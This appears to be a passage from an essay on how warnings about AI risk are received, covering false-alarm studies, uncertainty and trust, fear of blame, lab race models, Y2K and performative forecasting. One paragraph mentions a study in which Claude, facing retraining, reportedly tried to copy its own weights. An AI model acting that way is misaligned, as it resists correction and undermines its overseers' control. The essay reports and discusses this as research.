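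False alarms did not make players less willing to follow advice to carry on as usual. Bolton and Katok explain that players who stop believing a forecast do what they would have done without it. Losing credibility would therefore most weaken warnings that ask people to change something, as most warnings about AI do. But players' willingness to depart from the usual choice when the forecast called for it did not fall over the 100 rounds, because they also got better at the game with practice, which roughly made up for the false alarms.

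Giving people the probability helped more than explaining the advice. In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them exactly how the computer weighed the cost against the chance of a loss. These students were no more likely than the others to follow advice to depart from their usual choice. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, explaining the formula or the long-run benefit of following the advice did not improve trust or decisions either. If AI warnings work the same way, a developer's estimate of how likely the danger is would be more useful than an explanation of its rules for classifying a model as dangerous.

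### After a single false alarm

The students in these games saw dozens of forecasts, but someone who warns about a new danger may have given only one warning before. Israel's earthquake warning system gave its first public alert on 26 October 2024, to more than a million people, after it misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake.

Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon after the alert. They could compare people who received it with people who did not, because it had gone only to some areas. They had also registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results later. Most people were still willing to follow earthquake alerts and were quite tolerant of false ones. They also wanted alerts for earthquakes strong enough to feel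 but too weak to do damage.

However, respondents were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. Israel had by then had almost daily missile alerts for a year, so people may have been readier to forgive mistakes about a danger they knew was real. If so, false alarms about unfamiliar dangers would damage trust more, which would be bad news for people who warn about AI. The survey can't confirm this because the two kinds of alert differ in many other ways. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did at the next alert.

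In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie advises agencies to explain every false alarm. Mackie says people respond differently to one false alarm than to repeated ones, and that those who understand what went wrong are usually no less responsive to the next warning. The Israeli case is consistent with this, since the mistake had a simple cause.

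A false alarm can also hurt people who believe it, even if it doesn't reduce their trust. Mackie reports that some people had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress after Hawaii's false alert of January 2018. In the cost-loss rule, that harm counts toward the cost of the precaution, not the loss of credibility.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often worry that the public will take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others also read that there was "some uncertainty" and the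 figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated the number and the people who had produced it on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a statement that it was uncertain | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or the source. The verbal statement reduced trust in the number by one point and in the source by about a third of a point.

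When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, giving the uncertainty as a range reduced trust in the source by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations, while stating it in words reduced that trust by 0.21. Trust in the number fell more, by 0.15 with a range and 0.55 with words.

Some loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable, because the number deserves less confidence. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, says this in its *Paper Summary* and takes the paper as reassurance that numerical uncertainty is fine when talking to the public. That is a fair reading of the results on numbers, but people who warn about AI often state their uncertainty only in words.

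Small differences in presentation also affected trust. The third experiment used a reported fall in British unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Giving this very wide range alongside the central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range alone did. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty.

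When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that people had no way of knowing whether the range was wide for such a figure. A forecaster who gives a range for an AI capability should therefore say whether it is wider or narrower than usual.

The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more divisive subject. People with negative views of immigration trusted both the figures and their source less, but they reacted to stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent, either alone or with a range of 3.7 to 4.1. As in the laboratory, those who saw the range thought the figure was more uncertain.

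Those figures described the present or recent past. A forecast might fare worse, because people already think of the future as uncertain, or better, because they don't expect anyone to know it exactly. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of figure during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Their larger study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, used an estimate that 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10 to 34 per cent may have slightly reduced trust in the figure, but it had no effect on trust in the people who produced it. In the second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about either current or projected deaths, and a numerical range again had very little effect on trust in either case. Across the two studies, Kerr and colleagues found that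 saying only that a figure was uncertain could reduce trust in both the figure and its source.

Other studies have had mixed results. In one experiment cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. In other studies, some people took a range as a sign of honesty, and others took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. But based on the two large studies by Kerr and colleagues, stating the uncertainty is unlikely to seriously reduce trust in the source, at least when the source is official and the subject is health.

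### When the forecast fails or the advice changes

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after people read a number, before anyone could find out whether it was right. For an early warning, people's trust later may matter more, because an early result is especially likely to need correction.

The best evidence comes from the games, where Bolton and Katok found that wrong forecasts damaged credibility less when players had seen a probability. They suggest that the damage depends on the gap between how certain a forecast sounds and how certain it is. Someone told to "take precautions" may feel misled when nothing happens, whereas someone told "30 per cent" knew that this was the more likely outcome.

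The road-salting task supports the same conclusion. In an early version, the errors in the temperature forecasts doubled for half of the game. Everyone made worse decisions during that half, but the decisions of students who saw the chance of freezing worsened less than those of students who saw only a single temperature. When the bad forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved. People who publish early are in a similar position, since their least reliable results come first. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, a forecaster who sounds certain at the start could still be distrusted long after their methods have improved.

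Warning people that a figure may change does not seem to reduce trust much. In another experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe, people read an estimate of Britain's national income, and some also read that it was likely to be revised as new information came in. The caveat did not affect trust in the source. This result does not show that the caveat protects trust once the figure is revised. Kerr and colleagues think that openness might help to build trust when information is changing, but their experiments did not follow people through a change in official advice.

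### From tornadoes to AI

AI developers have given only a handful of public warnings, too few to produce the warning fatigue that researchers look for in tornado counties. Nobody has tested whether people react to AI warnings as players did in Bolton and Katok's game. If they do, three false alarms would cut the odds of their responding to the next warning by about 25 per cent for warnings without probabilities and about 15 per cent for warnings with them. A 25 per cent drop is large enough to matter, but it would not justify silence about a serious danger.

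People are also unlikely to find out whether an AI warning was right. Israelis learned that there had been no earthquake, and the students saw the temperature every morning. But Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in a report about another model, so anyone who had read only the original alert would still have thought the question was open.

When nobody learns the outcome, whether people remember a warning as sensible or as a false alarm may depend on how much they already trusted the forecaster. Evidence from tornado warnings suggests this, because people's estimates of the false alarm ratio followed their trust in the forecaster more closely than they followed the actual record. The reaction to GPT-2 also fits. Researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention long before anyone could know whether the danger was real, so fewer false alarms would not have prevented that reaction.

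An AI developer can profit from its own warnings, while the US National Weather Service doesn't profit from people's fear of tornadoes. Even so, a third of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought of a false alarm as a warning without good cause. The experiments on uncertainty mostly used official reports, civil servants and statisticians as sources, so it is unclear whether a numerical range would do as little harm to trust in a company with a product to launch. Some readers might see a wide range from such a company as honest, while others might suspect it of leaving itself room to be right whatever happened. An outside evaluator with no stake in sales is closer to the sources in the experiments.

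The usual wording of AI warnings may reduce trust further. Saying "we cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous admits uncertainty without giving a number, like the verbal statements that reduced trust in the experiments. The comparison is loose, because those statements qualified a figure that readers had already seen. It still gives developers a reason to publish a probability, or at least a range with a central estimate, when they have a basis for one. An invented precise figure would give people another reason for distrust when it proved wrong.

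A developer whose warning proves false could also follow Mackie's advice and announce the mistake, and the reason for it, as prominently as it announced the warning. Companies are reluctant to do this, perhaps because it would draw attention to a false alarm that people would otherwise forget. The Israeli survey suggests that people can forgive such a mistake, but a public record of mistakes would also give them grounds to lose confidence in a developer that kept making the same one.

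None of these findings gives a value for T, the loss of future credibility in the cost-loss rule. Researchers could start to measure T with an experiment much like the existing ones. They could show people a warning about an AI system from either a company or a public institute, with or without a probability, then tell them that the danger had not appeared and see how they respond to a second warning. Ideally, the participants would include some of the software maintainers and hospital managers who have to act on such warnings, because almost everything known about the cry-wolf effect comes from studies of students and householders.

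## Why do people warn too little or too much, and why are they disbelieved?

The studies of false alarms measured how listeners react to warnings, but fear of blame keeps some people from giving one at all. Others stand to gain attention, investment or an advantage over competitors by warning, and listeners who know this may dismiss a true warning.

### Fear of blame

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people on why people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters. In the first, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance that a new virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never came. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 if they had to use their own names and 5.25 if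 they could stay anonymous. Those who could stay anonymous were also much less worried about blame.

The cost-loss rule easily justifies this warning. Even if the virus killed only two million people, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at a cost of $100,000 per life.

Fear of blame was stronger for unlikely dangers. In another study, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths was about the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely (3.67, compared with 3.24). The pattern was similar among elected local officials who imagined warning of a loss of revenue.

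Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers to imagine warning the public and the government about two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely, severe risk than for warning of a likely, smaller one (average ratings of 3.56 and 2.96).

Their worry has some basis. Participants in a later study thought a warning less justified if the danger did not occur, even though the warner could not have known that beforehand. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake. People blamed a warner less and trusted them more if the warner had said how likely the danger was. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* says listeners should also consider, after a warning comes to nothing, how likely the next one is to be right and whether that probability is high enough to justify precautions.

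Most of these studies used imaginary situations. Even the people who had to warn publicly about the virus leaned towards doing so (4.56, above the midpoint of the scale), and anonymity added only 0.7 points. A real AI researcher with a job and a confidentiality agreement might be far more reluctant, or less reluctant if the danger seemed close.

People differ in what they personally stand to win or lose by warning, so fear of blame can keep some quiet while others constantly predict disasters and become famous when one happens (the forecaster's dilemma). Suppose an official loses one unit of reputation after a false alarm and gains three after a correct warning. She does best to keep quiet until the danger is 25 per cent likely. A commentator who loses one unit and gains 49 does best to warn once the danger is more than 2 per cent likely. Neither threshold depends on how much harm the warning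 would prevent.

Being the first to warn is especially hard. Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more willing to warn if others already had, and used a simulation to show how a few bold warners could start a chain of warnings. Suppose five experts know of a danger. One will warn alone, another will warn once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All five will end up warning, but if a confidentiality agreement silences the first, nobody will. Listeners may then take the silence as a consensus that there is no danger. If all five do speak, listeners may give their consensus too much weight, because four of the experts were partly following the others.

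*On closed-door AI safety research* lists reasons for companies to stay silent: competition, bad publicity, the effort of publishing and the risk of helping attackers. It cites a 2025 study that found makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons. The evidence about leading AI companies is thinner and comes from a few current and former employees who say that some safety research stays unpublished.

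### Warning for gain

In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had filed a preliminary application for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. That month, Daily Sabah reported that both companies were also warning about AI that could design its own successors with little human help, and had suggested international arrangements to slow the industry.

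David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Gary Marcus criticised OpenAI in 2024 for understating a danger, but later said the companies' talk of a slowdown seemed to him like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash against AI.

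These accusations need different evidence. If a company warns in order to get regulation, we would expect it to lobby for strict rules. But *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores accused technology companies generally of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Lobbying against audits fits Marcus's charge better than Sacks's. However, Sacks was talking about Anthropic, and a company can want some rules while opposing others. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

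In September, the newsletter Big Technology defended people who warn about AI. It argued that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. Politicians had responded to warnings by Anthropic researchers with calls for hearings and pauses, which could hurt the company just when it needed fast growth to support its share sale. The newsletter thought many people in Silicon Valley sincerely feared that AI could harm humanity, though it dismissed the percentages they put on that risk as guesswork. It also accepted that employees who speak out can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs.

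That defence works better for employees than for companies. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone may well damage his employer's share sale. Marcus, however, was discussing proposals by the companies themselves, which they can make without giving up much. Anthropic, for instance, proposed suspending development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition that, according to Daily Sabah, is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. Marketing can also backfire, so a warning that hurts a company may still have been intended as marketing. OpenAI's August notice about Astra is better evidence of sincerity, because the company stopped some of its own work on the model without waiting for its rivals.

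A warning can be true even if the company is proven to have a motive for giving it. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 20 per cent likely, and the company would warn nine times in ten if the danger were real. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how often the company would warn if there were no danger.

| Chance that the company would warn of a danger that isn't real | Listener's estimate of the danger after the warning |
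|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

At worst, the warning is worthless and the listener's estimate returns to 20 per cent. That may still be high enough to justify a cheap precaution, so proof that a company profits from fear is a reason to look for other evidence rather than to stop worrying.

People made the same accusation well before 2026. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the claim that Elon Musk talked about AI risk to win the technological race or increase sales. The survey replies that two years before anyone made that claim, Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial. The gift suggests that he was sincere, but people can profit from warnings they believe. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his competitors' alternating current was deadly. High-voltage alternating current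 does kill people, and Edison seems to have believed his warning, but the campaign also served his business.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Some critics say AI safety advocates have already used up their credibility. At the DealBook Summit in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said there was "a crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world didn't end. The investor Sarah Guo compared fears about AI to earlier fears about trains and electricity.

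Defenders reply that the critics rarely cite a prediction that failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for AI development to stop. None of the three gave a date for a catastrophe. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proven wrong until 2043. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because it feared misleading text and other misuse, and did not claim that the model might end the world.

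A safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions that had since failed, and accepted none of those offered in the replies. That is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. Some replies included proposals that look too strict in hindsight. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit, treated models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a possible threat to humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers had not intended. Meta had already released Llama 2-70B, which Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²³ operations to train, and no such threat resulted.

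People can propose regulating such models without predicting that they will cause a disaster, just as a council can hire a night watchman without predicting a burglary. But a low threshold implies that someone thought the danger was great enough to justify the burden of the rules, and critics can fairly ask how likely they thought a disaster was.

Warners can also avoid failed predictions by never making any that could fail. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates, while holding that AI could improve itself and overpower humanity at any point. Critics have good reason to distrust a prediction that its author can postpone indefinitely. But a warner who doesn't know the date would have to invent one. Such a warner could instead give a probability for each of the next ten years, which others could eventually score. The advocate who made the appeal did concede that the accusation would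 be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not emerged within ten years, by about 2035.

Supporters sometimes exaggerate a finding when they repeat it. After a 2024 study of how Anthropic's model Claude reacted to the prospect of retraining, a Twitter account that campaigns on AI risk announced that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a model. One of the study's researchers objected that readers might think this had happened outside an experiment. Another commenter thought the post was a fair summary because it nearly quoted the researcher's words. But people who later learned that researchers had set up the situation could feel misled even if every word was accurate.

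The critics therefore haven't shown that advocates made many specific predictions of catastrophe that failed, and the advocates can't point to a record of successful ones. Residents of tornado areas judged tornado warnings with little knowledge of their actual record. If people judge AI warnings the same way, proving the critics wrong may not restore much trust.

### Two laboratories in a race

A competitor has particular reason to doubt a warning, because its rival could be exaggerating the danger to get it to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

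The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that outcomes depend on past as well as present conditions. Both laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning does not get them to act together.

An invented example shows how such a trap can arise. Each laboratory would lose 100 in a disaster, and a safety project costs 5. If both run the project, the disaster can't happen, and if only one does, the probability of disaster halves. A laboratory that runs the project alone also loses 35 because its rival pulls ahead. The rival gains only 10, because it expects the first laboratory to start racing again soon.

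| Situation | Danger at which a laboratory should run the project |
|---|---|
| The two laboratories decide together | Above 5% |
| The rival is already running the project | Above 30% |
| The rival is racing | Above 80% |

If the danger is 50 per cent, two laboratories already running their projects will both continue, and each will lose 5. Two already racing will both keep racing and lose an average of 50 each, although they have the same evidence and interests as the first pair. Better evidence will get the racing pair to stop only if it raises their estimate of the danger above 80 per cent.

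The evidence therefore has to be credible, and the paper's second result is that laboratories can undermine its credibility by disclosing selectively. Suppose a laboratory reports three alarming test results. Each test gives an alarming result for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, independently of the others, and the rival initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If the laboratory ran only those three tests, the rival should raise its estimate to 94 per cent and stop racing. If the laboratory ran ten tests and disclosed only three alarming results, the estimate should rise only to 44 per cent, because even a harmless model would give at least three alarming results in ten about a third of the time.

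A rival that sees three test results but can't tell how many tests the laboratory ran has to allow for the possibility that it ran ten and reported the worst three. A laboratory that honestly ran only three will therefore meet some of the same disbelief as one that selected its results.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. One likely reason is that a laboratory gains little by exaggerating to someone who is about to find out. If it gains 10 from a successful exaggeration and loses 40 when exposed, exaggerating benefits it on average only when the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent.

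Early warnings can be hard for rivals to check, because the leading laboratory will usually see a new danger first and a rival a year behind has no comparable model to test. A rival a week behind can check the warning but would soon have discovered the danger anyway, so the warning gives it little extra time. AI 2027 puts the top American company's lead in 2025 at no more than two months, which suggests that its closest rivals could check many warnings fairly quickly. Laboratories further behind would need access to the leader's model or to an outside body that had tested it.

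Laboratory games give some support to the idea that fear of falling behind leads to risky choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants became more likely to choose unsafe development once a competitor had done so, even when they faced a substantial risk themselves. The researchers think that many who had no taste for risk chose it because staying safe put them at a growing disadvantage as the competitor gained speed. Companies have lawyers, investors and long-term reputations, so they may act differently. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

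Even laboratories that believe each other's warnings may fail to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research makes a disaster more likely as their technology advances. If neither firm trusts the other to be rational, they race until the disaster happens. If they partly trust each other to be rational, they may stop at once or race until the disaster happens.

In the model, when firms can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to go first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes Fudenberg and Koh's remark that each firm "would like to stop second". At intermediate trust, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that was otherwise possible. Even faster monitoring makes it possible again, because a firm that stops first doesn't have to wait long for its rival to respond.

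In practice, firms may not see each other's progress quickly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for this by assuming that firms can observe a rival's internal systems only after a delay. A developer that promised to stop could use that delay to keep working unseen.

### Which remedies fit which causes

Anonymity is the most direct remedy for fear of blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest systems that publish experts' estimates, arguments and evidence, along with their expertise and perhaps the type of organisation they work for, but keep their names secret. This would do little to reduce disbelief, because readers couldn't check whether an expert had something to gain. It might also fail to protect someone who warned about an unreleased model, since few people would have seen the results and the employer could often guess who gave the warning.

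Routine reporting can reduce both silence and exaggeration. If an institution regularly asks its experts to list every danger they see, including speculative ones, an expert who names an unlikely danger is only answering the question. Caviola and colleagues expect this to reduce the fear of blame. If every developer also has to report the same tests for every model, none can publicize only its most alarming results or leave them out.

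A joint statement helps when nobody wants to go first. The five experts in the earlier example could sign on the same day and share any blame. But if their statement relies on one test, five signatures don't add to the evidence from that test. A joint statement by leading AI companies also would not answer Sacks's accusation, because all of them might benefit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

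When people disbelieve a warning because its source has a motive to exaggerate, someone independent should verify the claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to independent checks of a fraction of their more important claims, chosen by lottery. If checkers examined one claim in five and always caught exaggerations, a developer that exaggerated five claims would have a 67 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The lottery would also make it harder for developers to offer only their safest claims for checking.

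Rival governments would need a verifier that both could trust. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes that two states require their AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The proposal mainly concerns how chips are used, and it would need other countries that host chips to cooperate.

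With similar records of safety tests, a rival could see whether a laboratory had run three tests or ten. An inspector could also find an alarming result that the laboratory had never reported, which a lottery among published claims can't reveal.

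## Can a published warning cause overreaction or change what it predicts?

A warning can lead people to prevent the event it describes, which makes a correct warning look false. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts, for instance if a forecast that powerful AI is close persuades investors to fund its development. People can also respond with more alarm, spending or legislation than the evidence supports.

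### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, engineers and consultants warned that power stations, banks and hospital equipment might fail together on 1 January 2000. The United States spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs, and no major breakdown followed there or abroad. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), judged the effort justified.

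The best evidence for that view comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. Thomas (2017) reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that in these tests, a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down and the security system at a Chrysler factory would not let anyone in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Some faults also went unrepaired. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

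Thomas led the work on the bug at the consulting firm Deloitte, so he had a stake in the verdict. He concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, though he thinks some exaggeration was necessary to get people to act.

The economist John Quiggin, one of the few public sceptics before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted, because countries that did much less came through equally well. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. He also points out that the consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, yet nobody reported a critical system failing that year.

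The quiet year of 1999 was strong evidence against a general collapse but only weak evidence against a few serious failures. If three critical systems were going to fail, and each had a 35 per cent chance of failing in 1999, there was a 27 per cent chance that none would fail that year. With ten such systems, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Italy is also a poor example of a country that did nothing. According to figures Thomas quotes, it spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with about $195 in the United States. The Conversation adds that software companies sent their repairs worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. Quiggin persuasively replies that if the danger lay in millions of devices that someone had to check one by one, repairs made elsewhere should not have saved Italy, and that if they did, Australia could have waited for them too.

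The repairs therefore very probably prevented some serious failures, but there is little sign that they prevented a collapse. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years later, Quiggin says that almost no peer-reviewed research has compared the costs and benefits and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

Forecasters can avoid part of this dispute by predicting what will happen to those who take no precautions. For example, engineers can check the claim "One unrepaired reactor in ten will shut down" on a test bench, even if every operator then makes the repair.

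### Forecasts that move their own target

The date on which the bug would strike was fixed, whatever anyone published about it. Forecasts about economies and technologies can change when the predicted events happen, because investors, companies and governments read them and respond. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as making a prediction that can change reality, and concentrates on cases where the prediction changes the thing it predicts.

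Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p, and f(p) is the probability after people have responded to it:

- Criminals break into a hospital program this year: f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, because a higher forecast makes more hospitals repair it.
- A company builds a certain powerful model this year: f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, because a higher forecast attracts more investment.

In the hospital case, the danger is 60 per cent if the forecaster publishes nothing, which here has the same effect as publishing zero. If she publishes 60 per cent, hospitals respond and the danger falls to 30 per cent, so her forecast is wrong. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 40 per cent, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In the investment case, 40 per cent is also the only forecast that stays correct, although the probability would have been 20 per cent if she had published nothing.

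The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought accurate economic forecasts were impossible because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, describes how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s. They showed that there must be a forecast that matches the outcome it causes, as long as a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Finding that forecast still requires knowing how the outcome depends on what is published, and people who study AI can rarely do more than guess how a government or a rival company will react.

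A fixed rule for responding can make the outcome jump instead of changing continuously with the forecast. Suppose a government halts a project whenever its forecast chance of success reaches 50 per cent, which cuts the actual chance from 80 per cent to 10. No single published figure can be right, because any forecast below 50 leads to 80 and any forecast of 50 or more leads to 10. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can always meet a different standard of accuracy, under which a given set of statistical tests cannot tell real outcomes from ones drawn using the forecasts. He also warns that forecasts that are accurate in this sense are often undesirable.

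A hypothetical example shows how a forecast can change what it predicts. Two laboratories will rush to build a dangerous system if a respected forecaster puts its chance of arriving this year at 50 per cent or more. The chance is 95 per cent if they rush and 10 per cent if they hold back, so the forecaster would be right if she published either figure. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 if she publishes 95 per cent and 0.09 if she publishes 10 per cent. If she cares only about her score, she will publish 95 per cent and start the race.

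The forecaster could instead publish two conditional forecasts, one assuming the laboratories rush and one assuming they hold back. Readers could then see that the danger depends on what the laboratories do.

### Do short timelines speed up the race?

Critics fear that published AI forecasts could set off a race to build powerful AI. A forecast that it is two years away could make getting there first look more rewarding, so investors would put in more money. Governments would start to treat AI as a contest they might lose, developers would have less time for testing, and the technology would arrive sooner and in a more dangerous form. A scenario like AI 2027 could have that effect even if its authors meant it as a warning.

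The usual reply is that developers learn little from a trend line drawn from public test scores, because they see their own results months before outsiders do. This reply is strongest for that sort of forecast and weakest for an impressive result from a secret model, which shows rivals that the capability is possible. Howard made a similar point about GPT-2 when he said that showing something is possible is often the hardest step. The reply also doesn't cover investors and politicians, who have no internal results.

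People can also know a fact for years without acting on it. Americans had heard about Soviet advances in bombs and missiles before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress passed a large education act within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But Sputnik was a visible achievement, and a forecast on a website might not have prompted Congress to act.

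There is little direct evidence on this question for AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of human extinction increased hype and investment, and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more people to worry. This is plausible, but no measurements support it, and it concerns talk of danger more than forecasts with dates. The critics' case would be stronger if someone showed that, after an influential forecast, developers' orders for computing power rose by more than existing plans implied.

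Politicians sometimes respond to a warning by talking about rivals. When AI researchers spoke publicly about extinction in September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that guardrails were needed but that America must not lose its edge over China. He might well have said the same without the warnings.

### The Citrini sell-off

Officials sometimes fear the public's reaction more than the danger. According to The Canberra Times, the Australian Treasury advised before 2000 that the greatest immediate threat from the Y2K bug seemed to be a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers. In February 2026, a story about AI appeared to cause a similar loss of confidence on the American stock market.

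On Sunday 22 February the investment research firm Citrini Research posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes it, AI has replaced masses of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent. The essay stated clearly that it was not a prediction.

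The Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points (roughly 1.6 per cent) the next day. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that three software companies named in the essay, Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, each fell more than 9 per cent, and that IBM fell 13 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

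The essay was partly responsible for the fall. One writer at TheStreet Pro called it the primary reason for the selling, while a colleague there noted that the financial press had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. The essay spread over a weekend, when the market was closed, so we can't use the timing of the fall to separate its effect from that of other weekend news. But the pattern of losses points to AI. Software, payment and delivery companies fell hard while retailers held up, and new fears about tariffs should have hurt shops that sell imported goods.

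Investors were also nervous and selling for the same reason before Citrini's essay appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies that AI might displace. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay comparing the moment to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

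The size of the fall gives a rough idea of how far investors' beliefs would have had to shift. If the scenario would cut share prices by 38 per cent, an investor who raised its probability from zero to 4 per cent would value shares about 1.5 per cent lower. A rise of 4 percentage points is large for a story that mostly retold familiar fears, but it isn't absurd. IBM's 13 per cent fall is harder to explain this way. Even if the scenario would make IBM worthless, investors would have had to raise the scenario's probability by 13 points, so either the company had other bad news or investors overreacted.

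Some investors may also have sold because they expected others to sell, whatever they thought of the story. Such selling makes a fall in prices self-fulfilling for a while. This overreaction was easier to correct than most, because Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, and anyone it convinced could buy the shares back cheaply.

### Distraction and excessive regulation

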